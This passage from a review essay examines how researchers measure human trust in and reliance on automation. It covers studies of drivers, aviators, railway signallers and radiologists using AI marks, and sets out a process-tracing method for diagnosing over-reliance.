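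These results are preliminary because they come from twelve young volunteers doing an artificial task. They suggest that researchers who study drivers should record blinks as well as where the driver looks. If monitoring drops late in a long drive while blinks become longer and more frequent, drowsiness is a better first guess than growing trust.

Disengagement is harder to separate from trust. Ficarella and colleagues didn't measure trust, and a person can disengage because she trusts the automation, because she is bored, or both. A researcher may even misjudge the direction of the change from her gaze. In a car with a side task, a driver who looks up less is usually busy with the task. In a car without one, a driver whose mind has wandered may stare at the road ahead, which a time-based measure would count as more monitoring. Monitoring frequency would fall, because she is no longer switching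 between areas. The researcher would have to ask her what she was thinking about, which raises all the difficulties of asking during the task.

### Watching an obstacle and driving into it

Whether a driver would step in when the car failed matters more for safety than whether she trusts it. Looking at the road is necessary for stepping in but may not be enough. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compared people driving a simulator themselves with people supervising Level 2 automation, which steers and controls speed but needs constant supervision. In all three events that turned into real hazards, drivers began their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later with the automation. The time they took to look at a hazard differed in only one comparison, and the researchers think that difference may have been due to chance. Drivers using the automation seem to have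 seen the hazards about as soon as manual drivers did but acted on them later.

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested whether drivers would act at all. In three experiments, they put 106 Volvo employees in a real car on a test track. The car followed another at up to 70 km/h and drove itself almost flawlessly for 30 minutes. Then the car in front swerved around an obstacle, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag, revealing it about three seconds before the test car would reach it. Drivers could also have glimpsed the obstacle earlier, from a bend 14 seconds away.

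In the first experiment, the car braked by itself, and only 6 of the 30 drivers steered to avoid the obstacle. The researchers had asked the drivers to supervise the car but didn't remind them to. Eleven drivers looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. These results might suggest that most drivers didn't steer because they weren't paying attention.

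In the other two experiments, the car did not brake, and it reminded drivers to watch the road when they looked away too much. The researchers told the 16 drivers in the second experiment that they were responsible for intervening. Halfway through, the car also drifted into the next lane, which should have shown them that it could fail. The 60 drivers in the third were trained beforehand on the car's limitations, including that it would not brake for certain obstacles. Half also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

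The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and, where required, their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) crashed with their eyes on the obstacle. Sixteen of them were among the 60 drivers who had received the detailed training. The other five were in the second experiment, and all five had their eyes on the path ahead for the whole of the last five seconds.

In interviews, the five drivers who crashed in the second experiment said that they had trusted the car, realized too late that they had to act, or felt unsure what their role required. One "thought the car would steer away from the bag". On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.5 for the eleven who avoided the bag. The ratings were given after the event, so some drivers may have been explaining the crash to themselves. But their answers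 fit what they did, and the mistake they described resembles that of the pilots who looked at VNAV ALT and expected the descent to begin. Victor and colleagues call this an *expectation mismatch*, in which the driver sees the threat but predicts that the automation will deal with it.

The 28% crash rate is a poor estimate of how often drivers would crash in real traffic. The drivers worked for the company that built the car, there was no other traffic, and some of them said that hitting the object in a controlled test would probably not have been dangerous. A driver who thinks the researchers have made the test safe has less reason to grab the wheel. Still, a few clear cases are enough to show that a person can watch an obstacle all the way to the collision.

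It also shows that once the car reminds drivers to watch the road, the share of time they spend looking at it no longer distinguishes trusting drivers from doubtful ones, because both look at it alike. The five drivers who crashed in the second experiment reported high trust and never took their eyes off the path in the final seconds before the crash, the opposite of what the usual convention predicts.

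Hand position may become uninformative in the same way. In the second experiment, drivers could put their hands where they liked, and taking the wheel was part of the decision to intervene. All eleven drivers who avoided the bag took hold of the wheel in the last five seconds, and none of the five who crashed did. When the car requires every driver to hold the wheel, a hand on it shows only that the driver is complying.

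## Recorded use compared with stated trust among aviators and railway signallers

When operators are free to switch automation on and off, their choices should reveal more about their trust than the behaviour of drivers whose cars make them hold the wheel. Two studies compared operators' choices with what they said about trust. Army aviators' stated trust did not predict how much they used the automation in a laboratory. However, railway signallers working in signalling centres tended to interfere with the automation less if they said they trusted it.

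### Seventeen aviators with four tasks each

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 US Army aviators with an average of about 2,200 flight hours. Working on a computer, the aviators simultaneously tracked a target with a joystick, managed resources, monitored a system and handled communications. Automation could take over any of these four tasks. Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

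The researchers took three measures from the log. *Delegation* means switching the automation on without a prompt. *Compliance* means switching it on after a prompt, which appeared when performance on a task fell below a threshold. *Reliance* means how long the automation stayed on. This measure doesn't show whether the reliance was appropriate, because an aviator who leaves the automation on for three minutes gets the same score whether it is working well or badly.

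Before the trials, the aviators answered six questions about their general tendency to trust automation. After each trial, they completed a 12-item checklist about their trust in the automation. Those with a stronger general tendency to trust gave higher ratings on the checklist (p = 0.047). But neither questionnaire predicted whether they delegated or complied, or how long they left the automation on (every p-value was above 0.38). Ranes and colleagues call this a "belief-behavior gap".

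The kind of task was a better guide to delegation. Aviators delegated resource management in 59 of 68 trials and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. Workload ratings were higher where aviators followed prompts, averaging 20.8 compared with 15.9 where they didn't. However, prompts appeared only after performance had dropped, so struggling aviators probably had more of them to follow.

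### What the two coefficients mean

The researchers fitted mixed-effects models, which allow each aviator a different baseline, to find out what led to longer use. The coefficients were 0.309 for delegation and 0.193 for compliance (both p < 0.001). If these refer to the share of task time, as the researchers' graphs suggest, automation use in a five-minute trial was about 93 seconds longer with delegation and about 58 seconds longer with compliance.

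Ranes and colleagues conclude that people leave automation on for longer when they have chosen to use it. The evidence for this is weaker than the two small p-values make it look, because each comes from testing a coefficient against zero, not against the other coefficient. The standard errors are 0.041 and 0.052, so if the estimates are independent, the difference between them has a standard error of √(0.041² + 0.052²), or 0.066, and a p-value of about 0.08.

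Timing could also produce the difference. An aviator can delegate at the start of a trial but can't comply until a prompt appears. In a 300-second trial, an aviator who delegates after 30 seconds and leaves the automation on will use it for 270 seconds, while one who accepts a prompt after 120 seconds and leaves it on will use it for 180. To test whether choice matters, the researchers could compare how soon aviators switched the automation off after each kind of start.

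### How much a missing correlation shows

With so few people, the study could easily have missed a real link between trust and use. If the true correlation between aviators' general trust and their use of automation were 0.3, a simple test on 17 people would detect it only about one time in five.

Other research suggests that the link is usually weaker. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, averaged published correlations between people's stated trust and their use of automation or agreement with it. The average was 0.15, so trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in use. Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, but the highest came from only six people. Patton found a stronger average correlation, −0.31, between trust and how much people looked at the automation. That average comes from only three correlations,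 two from the 35 drivers studied by Hergeth and colleagues and one from another group of six people.

The aviators' results are therefore as consistent with a weak link between stated trust and recorded use as with no link. They are better evidence that a trust questionnaire can't replace a log of use than that trust has no influence on use.

### Signallers on an ordinary afternoon

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, studied railway signallers who had worked for years with Automatic Route Setting (ARS), which sets the routes for trains through a stretch of railway. ARS follows the timetable and decides which train goes first when some are late. It doesn't show which route it will set next, so signallers have to predict what it will do. A signaller who expects a poor decision can set the route manually before ARS does, disable ARS on part of the track, or turn it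 off.

A separate safety system, the interlocking, prevents unsafe routes. A signaller who distrusts ARS is therefore more likely to be worried about delays than collisions, as Balfe (2010) points out in *Appropriate automation of rail signalling systems*, the thesis that first reported the study.

The study covered 21 signallers, all with at least five years' experience of ARS, at eight workstations in four centres. A researcher sat near each signaller from 4.30 to 6 p.m. and coded the signaller's activity every five seconds, giving 1,080 codes per session. The main categories were monitoring, intervening, planning, communicating and *quiet time*, which meant anything not directly related to signalling, such as reading a newspaper or making tea. The researcher coded monitoring only when the signaller was doing nothing else. After further training, a second observer agreed with 80% of the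 codes (kappa 0.65).

| Activity | Average share of session | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 48% | 16–73% |
| Quiet time | 22% | 4–66% |
| Intervening | 9% | 1–19% |

Intervention times ranged from about one minute to 17 minutes. Traffic was nearly the same from one session to the next, so much of the variation at each workstation must have come from the signallers.

After the session, each signaller rated his agreement with 19 statements about ARS. To allow for differences between workstations, the researchers ranked the signallers within each one, then compared those who did the most of each activity with those who did the least. For intervention, the low group had eight signallers and the high group had five.

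The low-intervention group agreed more with "I trust ARS" (p < 0.05). They were also more likely to say they understood how ARS worked and why it made its decisions, and that they could rely on it to work properly. Signallers with more quiet time were more likely to find ARS easy to understand and to believe it was right when they were unsure. The signallers who monitored most did not differ from those who monitored least on any statement.

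Quiet time is a doubtful sign of trust, however. Balfe thinks it depends largely on how sociable a signaller is, and two signallers spent much of their sessions talking to the researcher. The monitoring code is also crude, because the researcher judged from posture whether a signaller was monitoring actively or passively. Without an eye-tracker, the researcher could not always tell whether a signaller leaning back in his chair was looking at the screens.

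The result for intervention is compatible with the aviator study, although the two seem to conflict, because a true correlation of 0.3 could have produced both studies' results. The difference in overall trust between the groups corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.9, and leaving out the middle group tends to exaggerate a relationship.

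Comparing 19 statements across three activities gives 57 tests, of which about three should reach p < 0.05 by chance. Nine did, seven of them for intervention. That is encouraging, but the seven results are not independent confirmations, because signallers who like ARS will tend to answer many of the statements favourably.

### Why understanding separated the groups

In most laboratory research, trust and use depend heavily on how reliable and competent the automation is. Among the signallers, responses to only one of the six statements about reliability and competence differed between those who intervened more and those who intervened less, compared with two of the three statements about understanding. Balfe and colleagues suggest that understanding and feedback may matter more than reliability in real safety-critical systems.

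A simpler explanation is that the signallers had much the same opinion of how well ARS performed. All agreed that it performed well in normal conditions, and most thought it performed badly during disruption. A statement that nearly everyone answers alike can't separate two groups, however important its subject is. Laboratory researchers vary reliability on purpose, so it has more chance to affect their results. If some signallers had used a version of ARS that often failed, reliability might well have separated them too.

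The gap between the two kinds of statement is also small, with *t* statistics of 2.85 and 2.78 for the two statements about understanding and 2.43 for the one about relying on ARS to function as it should. With 13 people, a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

The signallers were also rating their own understanding, which may be better or worse than they think. Six of them disagreed that ARS always makes the same decision in the same circumstances. Balfe points out that it must, because it follows fixed rules, and concludes that these signallers probably didn't fully know what ARS takes into account. A researcher could measure understanding directly by showing signallers a traffic situation and asking which route ARS will set. If those who predicted best also intervened least, that would be much stronger evidence that understanding reduces unnecessary intervention.

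### What a gap between word and deed can mean

One possibility is that the questionnaire measures trust badly. The aviators' scores on two questionnaires agreed, but this could be because some people tend to tick high numbers on any questionnaire. A better test is whether the ratings respond to changes in the automation. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed experiments that varied the automation's reliability and found that trust ratings rose twice as fast as use when reliability increased.

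The aviators used the automation about equally at 70% and 90% reliability. Ranes and colleagues suggest that they considered both good enough, but don't report whether trust ratings changed. The aviators completed the trust checklist after every trial, so the researchers already have the data to check. If trust fell at 70% while use stayed the same, the checklist probably measured a real change in attitude that didn't affect behaviour. If neither changed, the aviators may not have noticed the difference, because the researchers lowered reliability by adjusting how fast the automation responded and how closely it kept to its targets, which is harder to spot than an outright failure.

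The gap between use and stated trust may also arise because trust varies from task to task. Suppose an aviator's trust in the automation is 6 out of 7 for tracking and 2 for communications, and he delegates only tracking. His use matches his trust in each task, but a single rating of 4 for the whole system wouldn't show why he delegated one and not the other. The checklist produced one rating per trial for all four tasks. Separate ratings for each task would show whether the gap comes from averaging. Researchers would then need to compare different aviators on the same task, because automation may save more effort on tracking than on communications.

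Use also depends on how well people think they can do the job themselves. In one of Patton's experiments, a simulated warehouse task, people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their self-confidence. An aviator who rates his trust at 5 and his own skill at 6 may therefore use the automation less than one who rates them at 4 and 2, even though he trusts it more. To detect this, researchers would need to ask about self-confidence in each task, which Ranes and colleagues did not do.

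Workload could lead aviators to use automation they distrust. An extra 10% of task time on automation was associated with about one more point of task score, but not with lower workload ratings. Ranes and colleagues infer that the aviators kept monitoring the automation after handing a task over. They recorded the aviators' gaze but left it out of this analysis. An aviator who hands over tracking but keeps looking back at it may be relying on the automation without trusting it much. To test this with the gaze data, the researchers would also have to allow for the effect of workload on gaze.

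Rules and customs can also determine use. ARS is not allowed to send a second train into an occupied platform, so the signaller has to set that route himself however much he trusts the automation. Suppose two signallers each intervene for eight minutes, and the first spends six of them on routes that ARS can't set while the second spends one. The first has overridden ARS for two minutes and the second for seven, but the observation record shows eight minutes for both. Only one signaller in the study turned ARS off completely. He was at a workstation where most signallers leave it off, and he did not disagree with the statement that he personally preferred using it.

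The aviators' software could also take over a task without their approval, and researchers should exclude those periods before treating time on automation as the aviators' choice. For the signallers, researchers could separate required interventions from optional ones with a log of each intervention and of the routes ARS was permitted to set.

The log would still not show why a signaller made an optional intervention. After each session, Balfe asked signallers for their most common reasons, and they mentioned late trains, trains leaving a depot and the order in which trains should run. Some said they didn't trust ARS to set the route. She considered filming the sessions but decided that a fixed camera would not capture what was on the screens or why the signaller acted. She suggests adding verbal protocols. If a recording of the screens were replayed soon after the session, signallers could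 explain particular interventions instead of summarizing ninety minutes' work.

Such explanations would be especially useful for one signaller whom the researchers observed twice at the same workstation. ARS was running smoothly on both days, but he intervened far more on one than on the other. He filled in the questionnaire only once, so his answers can't explain the difference.

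## Radiologists reading mammograms with AI marks

Radiologists reading mammograms (breast X-rays) are easier to study than signallers or drone operators because the image stays still and each case ends in a decision, which in screening is usually whether to recall the woman for more tests. Researchers can also use old cases in which a biopsy or years of follow-up has settled whether there was cancer, so they know which AI advice was wrong and can count how often radiologists followed it.

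The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Very experienced readers chose the right category for 82.3% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Some of the drop may be because the mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder to categorize. The percentages can't show why readers followed the wrong suggestions.

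### Less of the breast, more of the lesion

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 12 screening radiologists, with a median of 12 years' experience, as they read 150 mammograms with and without AI. Half of the women had breast cancer. The software gave each examination a risk category, and readers could switch on marks that scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100. According to *Sharper Screening*, a summary of the study, readers tended to look over more of the breast before switching on the marks, then concentrated on the marked regions.

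| Average | Without AI | With AI | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.97 | <0.001 |
| Sensitivity (cancers recalled) | 81.7% | 87.2% | 0.06 |
| Specificity (healthy women cleared) | 89.0% | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | 0.33 |
| Share of breast near a fixation | 11.1% | 9.5% | 0.004 |
| Fixation time on the lesion | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | 0.006 |
| Time to first fixation on the lesion | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | 0.13 |

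AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen woman with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen woman without it. AUC improved clearly. The average reading time hardly changed, but readers spent less time on examinations that the AI rated low-risk and more on those it rated medium- to high-risk.

"Near a fixation" means within 2.5 degrees of it, or about 3 cm on a screen 70 cm away. Even without AI, nearly 90% of the breast lay outside that range. These readers presumably took in much of the image through peripheral vision, so coverage is a poor measure of what they saw.

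### Efficiency or over-reliance?

Gommers and colleagues conclude that the search became more efficient. Skipping healthy tissue does no harm, but a radiologist who skips tissue because the AI has not marked it will also skip the cancers the AI missed. Her gaze record may look the same in both cases. To distinguish them, researchers can check whether radiologists find the cancers the AI missed as often with AI as without it. If they do, the narrower search did no harm.

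When the AI misses few cancers, overall sensitivity can't show whether its marks make readers less likely to find the ones it leaves unmarked. If the AI leaves 5 of 75 cancers unmarked and readers become 30 percentage points less likely to find those five, overall sensitivity falls by only 2 points. A small improvement on the other 70 would hide the loss.

Researchers also classify missed cancers by gaze. In a *search error*, the reader never looks at the lesion. In a *recognition error*, she looks too briefly to recognize it, and in a *decision error*, she looks longer but dismisses it. An increase in search errors with AI would suggest that readers had narrowed their search too far. *Sharper Screening* reports no significant difference in any of the three types, but readers missed cancers in only 165 of 900 readings without AI and 115 with it, so each type had few cases. Recognition and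 decision errors also differ by how long the reader looked, and the pilots who looked at VNAV ALT showed that looking time can reveal little about understanding.

In an editorial quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, the vision scientist Jeremy Wolfe drew nearly the opposite lesson. The AI alone had done better than the radiologists who used it, so they "could have had more faith in this AI". By that standard, they relied on it too little. Wolfe pointed out that the software could have cleared half of the normal mammograms without missing any cancers. But with only 75 cancers in the sample, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 4%, and a threshold chosen after seeing the results tends to look better than it is.

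### Rare targets without marks

In 2012, Wolfe, Trafton Drew and Corbin Cunningham reported an eye-tracking experiment on computer-aided detection (CAD), the older software that marks suspicious places in medical images. Volunteers who searched artificial images with CAD looked at less of each image than those who searched without it, and missed more of the targets that the software hadn't marked.

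In *Worse in real life* (2020), Drew, Guthrie and Reback made targets rarer than the 50% rate used in earlier work, because cancer is rare in screening. The harm to detection when CAD left a target unmarked grew. They found no such harm with interactive CAD, which assesses a location when the user asks. This suggests that people search better if they look for themselves first, as the radiologists in the 2025 study tended to do before they switched on the marks. Gommers told AuntMinnie that her team is now comparing AI advice shown immediately with advice shown on request.

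Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes Wolfe's assumption that about 0.4% of women in screening have cancer, compared with half of the women in the study. If the AI misses one cancer in ten, it will miss a cancer in only one examination in 2,500. Radiologists would rarely see such a case, and might learn of it only when the cancer appeared months or years later. They therefore have little chance to learn from experience when to doubt an unmarked image.

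### Cancers that the AI missed

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested readers on enough cases where the AI was wrong to measure the effect of its errors. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. The AI was wrong about nearly half of them, missing 14 cancers and marking something on 14 mammograms of women without cancer.

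For the 14 cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it (p < 0.01). A typical reader thus went from finding ten of them to finding five or six. Over-reliance would be expected to produce such a drop.

This evidence isn't quite conclusive, because readers also recalled fewer of the healthy women whose mammograms the AI had wrongly marked. They correctly cleared 21% of these women without AI and 39% with it. All readers had AI in the second round, so both changes could have occurred because readers had become less willing to recall anyone by then. The 26 cancers that the AI did mark provide a check, because a general reluctance to recall would lower sensitivity for those cancers too, while reliance on the marks would not.

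Low scores may also have reassured readers. The software displayed a mark for any score of 10 or more out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with two marks scored 35 and one scored 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something for recall without AI, but two did with it. The researchers counted the software's marks as false alarms, but readers may have taken their low scores to mean that cancer was unlikely.

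The readers' gaze changed much less than their decisions. On the cancers that the AI missed, they made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it (p = 0.03), a difference of less than one fixation over a 25-second reading. On the false alarms, their average fixation shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds (p < 0.01). The fixation rates are oddly low. People usually make two or three fixations a second, so the measure evidently leaves out much of what the eyes were doing.

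*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers, who attribute the missed cancers to reduced search effort and describe a "quicker, more superficial review" of the false alarms. The readers' decisions got worse for the missed cancers and better for the false alarms, so an analyst could not have told the two groups apart just from knowing that readers had looked a little less. The researchers found no change in fixations when the AI was right, which is some evidence that readers weren't just hurrying through familiar images.

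AI can improve readers' overall performance even if they do worse on the cancers it misses. If the AI marks 90% of cancers, a gain of 3.6 percentage points on those offsets a loss of 32 points on the rest. In this test set the AI marked only 65% of the cancers, so the gain would have to be about 17 points to offset the same loss. The improvement that Gommers and colleagues found is therefore compatible with a large loss on the few cancers their AI missed.

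### A radiologist who matched the boxes

*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) found that marks made radiologists search more. Three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays, 120 of which showed a nodule or mass. In one session, boxes marked 96 of the 120 lesions and wrongly marked 12 of the 60 normal images. The researchers placed the boxes themselves but told the radiologists that the boxes came from an AI with 80% sensitivity and specificity.

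The counts in the table follow from the published percentages. The gaze and time figures are medians for images with a correctly marked lesion.

| Without boxes → with boxes | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found, of the 96 lesions that got a box | 67 → 80 | 79 → 95 | 61 → 82 |
| Found, of the 24 lesions that never did | 14 → 17 | 16 → 2 | 11 → 13 |
| Share of lungs covered by gaze | 68% → 86% | 47% → 53% | 62% → 74% |
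| Reading time | 10.2 → 14.6 s | 4.4 → 5.2 s | 8.6 → 13.2 s |

With the boxes on screen, Radiologist 2 found only two of the 24 lesions that the boxes missed. This would not have been visible in the overall scores, which improved because the boxes were usually right. Sensitivity rose slightly, from 79.2% to 80.8%, and specificity rose from 63.3% to 81.7%. Both were almost the same as the boxes' own scores.

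A change in coverage would not have identified Radiologist 2 either, since all three radiologists covered more of the lungs with boxes than without. Radiologist 2 covered the least and read the fastest in both sessions, which may be a warning sign, but data from one person can't establish that. Coverage on the images where the boxes were wrong would be more informative.

Session order may also explain some of the extra looking, because all three radiologists read with boxes first, when the images were new to them. Taib and colleagues used the opposite order and found slightly less looking with AI on some cases, which also means less looking in the second session. Order is less likely to explain why the three radiologists' eyes reached the marked lesions 1.3 seconds sooner with boxes. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) reports a similar pattern with older CAD on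 colon scans, where readers looked at polyps sooner but took longer to read the scans.

### Reports that the AI has already filled in

AI can also write part of the report, leaving the radiologist to correct it. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists’ Gaze*, Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025) had eight readers (six residents and two medical students) report on 35 chest X-rays from intensive care in three ways. The readers wrote free text, filled in an empty template, or corrected a template that an AI had completed. The researchers warned them that the AI might make mistakes.

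Readers took 25 seconds per image with the pre-filled template, 37 with the empty one and 88 with free text. Agreement with a panel of six experts, measured by a weighted kappa, was 0.71 with the AI's entries and 0.60 with the empty template. Readers spent an average of 5.9 seconds less looking at the X-ray when the template was pre-filled, but neither this nor any other gaze measure differed significantly between the two templates. With eight readers and a strict threshold of p ≤ 0.01, the study could easily have missed a difference, so this is weak evidence that readers examined the images just as carefully when the AI had filled in the report.

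The areas of interest were also too large to show whether readers checked the AI's entries against the image. One covered the whole report and the other the whole X-ray. If the AI had entered a moderate effusion (a build-up of fluid) around the left lung, the data could show that a reader looked at the X-ray, but not whether she looked where the fluid should be. Smaller areas would let researchers match each entry with the part of the image that could confirm it.

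The AI's own entries had a kappa of 0.81, so on balance the readers' edits moved the reports further from the experts' view. Khoobi and colleagues take the gap as a sign that readers engaged critically with the AI. The readers evidently didn't accept everything, but much of what they rejected must have been right. This is under-reliance in the sense used for the other operators, though the same readers may also have left some of the AI's mistakes in place. Comparing each template before and after editing would show how often they made each kind of error.

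Neither the edits nor the gaze data show a reader's reasons. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they revised their assessments of mammograms after seeing AI output. When they changed the category of suspicion, they sometimes said the AI had pointed out a finding they had overlooked, and sometimes that they trusted it more than their own first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason they gave. Eye-tracking could help check whether a resident had overlooked a finding, because one who had already looked at it for several seconds had probably not overlooked it in the ordinary sense.

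## Combining the records to infer miscalibrated trust

To check a radiology resident's explanation against her gaze, a researcher has to align the two records in time and match them to the same piece of advice. The psychologist David Woods describes how to do this in a chapter of *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993). He calls the method *process tracing* because it reconstructs how an outcome came about, including what information was available, what people noticed and how they interpreted it. His sources include observation, logs, conversation, later reports and comments from other experts, and he checks each against the others.

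Suppose the operator who supervises four unmanned aircraft takes part in a 100-minute experiment. The planner proposes 100 routes, of which 80 are right and 20 would send an aircraft through a hazard. An eye-tracker records her gaze, the software logs her actions, and she thinks aloud. She can check a proposal against the raw data, which is the map of hazards.

Woods wants researchers to define their question and design situations that let them answer it before they collect any data. Here the question is why the operator accepts wrong routes. Every wrong route must therefore conflict with something visible on the map; otherwise, looking at the map couldn't have helped her reject it.

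### One clock, and a window for each advisory

The log, the eye-tracker and the microphone may run on separate clocks. At the start of the session, the experimenter can flash a square on the screen and sound a beep at the same moment, so every recording contains the same event. Repeating this at the end shows whether the clocks have drifted. Suppose the tracker's clock is 2.40 seconds ahead of the log's at the start and 2.64 seconds ahead at the end. If the drift was steady, the analyst subtracts 2.40 seconds from the first gaze samples, 2.52 from those halfway through and 2.64 from the last. Subtracting 2.40 throughout would place the last looks 0.24 seconds too late.

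The analyst then defines a time window for each proposal. The window should open when the hazard appears on the map, because the operator may have studied it before the proposal appeared, and close when she accepts or rejects the route. Later looks belong in a separate window because they can't have affected that decision, though they might lead her to reverse it. If two proposals are open at once, a look at the map may relate to either, so the analyst should mark it as shared.

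A long window can make an operator seem more careful than she is. If she glanced at the map at random, once every ten seconds on average, a three-second window would contain at least one glance 26% of the time and a 20-second window 86% of the time. Analysts can compare these windows with equally long periods when no proposal is open, as with the pilots' looks after a mode change.

Here is what the window for one of the wrong proposals might contain:

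| Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:08.5 | Log | A hazard appears on the map |
| 14:02:10.0 | Log | The planner proposes a northern route for aircraft 3 |
| 14:02:10.4 | Gaze | Three fixations on the proposal, 0.9 s in all |
| 14:02:10.6 | Speech | "It wants number three to go north, that's quicker, fine" |
| 14:02:11.5 | Gaze | One fixation on the map, 0.3 s |
| 14:02:13.1 | Log | The operator accepts the route |

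### Describing before interpreting

Woods recommends writing two accounts of each episode. The first describes what happened in the language of the job, for example that the operator looked at the map for 0.3 seconds and accepted the northern route. The second translates this into psychological terms, such as "checked the proposal but did not recognize the conflict". Keeping the accounts separate lets other researchers accept the first and dispute the second. Woods complains that many field studies jump from raw data to conclusions, so readers can only accept or reject the whole interpretation.

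For the second account, the coder goes through the steps from advisory to action. In this window, the operator noticed the proposal, probably read it, and looked at the map. She preferred the route because it was quicker, and she accepted it. There is no evidence she understood that the route crossed the hazard.

The coder should code each episode without knowing how it ended. Someone who knows the aircraft was damaged may see a 0.3-second glance as careless, while someone who believes the route was safe may see the same glance as an efficient check. One person can therefore prepare the windows, ending each at the click, and another can code them. A coder who sees the map can still work out which routes were wrong, so software can assign the fixations instead, and the coder can work on the speech from the transcript alone.

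To limit hindsight, Woods also reconstructs events from the point of view of the person involved. He assumes that people act reasonably given their knowledge, aims, time and workload, and asks how the situation must have looked for the action to make sense. For example, accepting the northern route would make sense if the operator thought the hazard was moving away. Woods believes that in supervisory work there is usually only one plausible interpretation, or very few. But even two can leave it unclear what went wrong, as with the pilots who looked at VNAV ALT and may have either missed the label or misunderstood the mode. He accepts that any reconstruction is still a story about what may have happened, though it becomes more believable if it accounts for everything in the records.

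Woods describes a further check, in which other experienced people are shown the evidence available at one moment, without the events that led up to it. If most operators shown the screen as it was at 14:02:13 would also accept the route, the acceptance is better evidence about the display than about this operator's trust.

Other methods besides thinking aloud can also change the task, as Woods points out. Hiding information until the operator asks for it, as the process-control simulation did, shows what she searches for but not whether she would have noticed a change on her own. Having two people work together produces natural conversation, but an operator may check more with a colleague than alone.

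### Over-reliance and under-reliance rates

Suppose that the log of all 100 proposals gives these totals:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right proposals | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Wrong proposals | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The operator accepted 90% of the proposals from a planner that was right 80% of the time. The two figures are fairly close, which might suggest that she relied on it about as much as it deserved. Separating the right proposals from the wrong ones gives a different picture:

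over-reliance rate = wrong advisories accepted ÷ all wrong advisories = 14 ÷ 20 = 70%

under-reliance rate = right advisories rejected ÷ all right advisories = 4 ÷ 80 = 5%

She made 82 correct decisions, only two more than if she had accepted every proposal. Matching her acceptance rate to the planner's reliability wouldn't necessarily have improved her decisions. If she had rejected 20 proposals at random, her acceptance rate would have been 80%, but she would have accepted about 16 of the 20 wrong routes and made only about 68 correct decisions.

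The over-reliance rate comes from only 20 wrong proposals, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 46% to 88%. Kohn and colleagues warn that turning counts of behaviour into proportions can introduce error, and give the example of four acceptances in five decisions becoming a "trust rate" of 0.8. The interval for that rate runs from about 28% to 99%. Experimenters therefore need many wrong advisories to measure one person's over-reliance, but a person may stop relying on an aid that is often wrong.

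Some of the 14 wrong acceptances may also be errors that operators would have made without the planner. If unaided operators would have chosen a route through the hazard in 3 of the 20 situations, the advice accounts for about 11 of the 14. Testing an unaided group, as the process-control experiment did, provides this comparison.

### Fourteen wrong acceptances

The rates measure how often the operator relied on wrong advice. To find out why, the researcher sorts the 14 wrong acceptances by what else the gaze and verbal records show in each window. Suppose that in six the operator never looked at the map, in five she looked but said nothing about a conflict, and in three she mentioned the conflict and then accepted the route anyway.

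Her acceptance of six wrong proposals without looking at the map suggests that she didn't verify them, provided the tracker was working and she hadn't studied the hazard earlier. Over-trust or lack of time could explain this. If most of the six occurred while other aircraft were waiting, she may need fewer aircraft or more time. If she was idle before and after each click, practice with a planner that makes mistakes is a better remedy. The right proposals are also evidence of how often she checks, because she can't know whether a proposal is wrong until she has checked it. If she also didn't look at the map for 24 of the 80 right ones, she leaves about 30% of all proposals unchecked.

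In the five windows where she looked but didn't mention a conflict, she may have looked without taking in the hazard, seen it without realizing that the route would cross it, or noticed the conflict and not said so. Telling her to check more often would do little good, since she had already looked. Drawing the proposed route across the hazard and highlighting where they meet would help more. To find out whether she had understood what she saw, the experimenter could stop a later session right after a decision and ask her, as the Berlin group did.

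The three conflicts that she voiced and then overruled are the clearest evidence that she deferred to the planner. If she said, "That goes right through the storm, but it must know something," she had the information to reject the route but gave the planner's recommendation more weight. Showing which hazard data the planner uses, and how old they are, would let her judge whether it had better information than she did. But the researcher should check the wording before blaming trust, because "That goes through the storm, but I'd have to redo all four" suggests that rejecting a route takes too much work.

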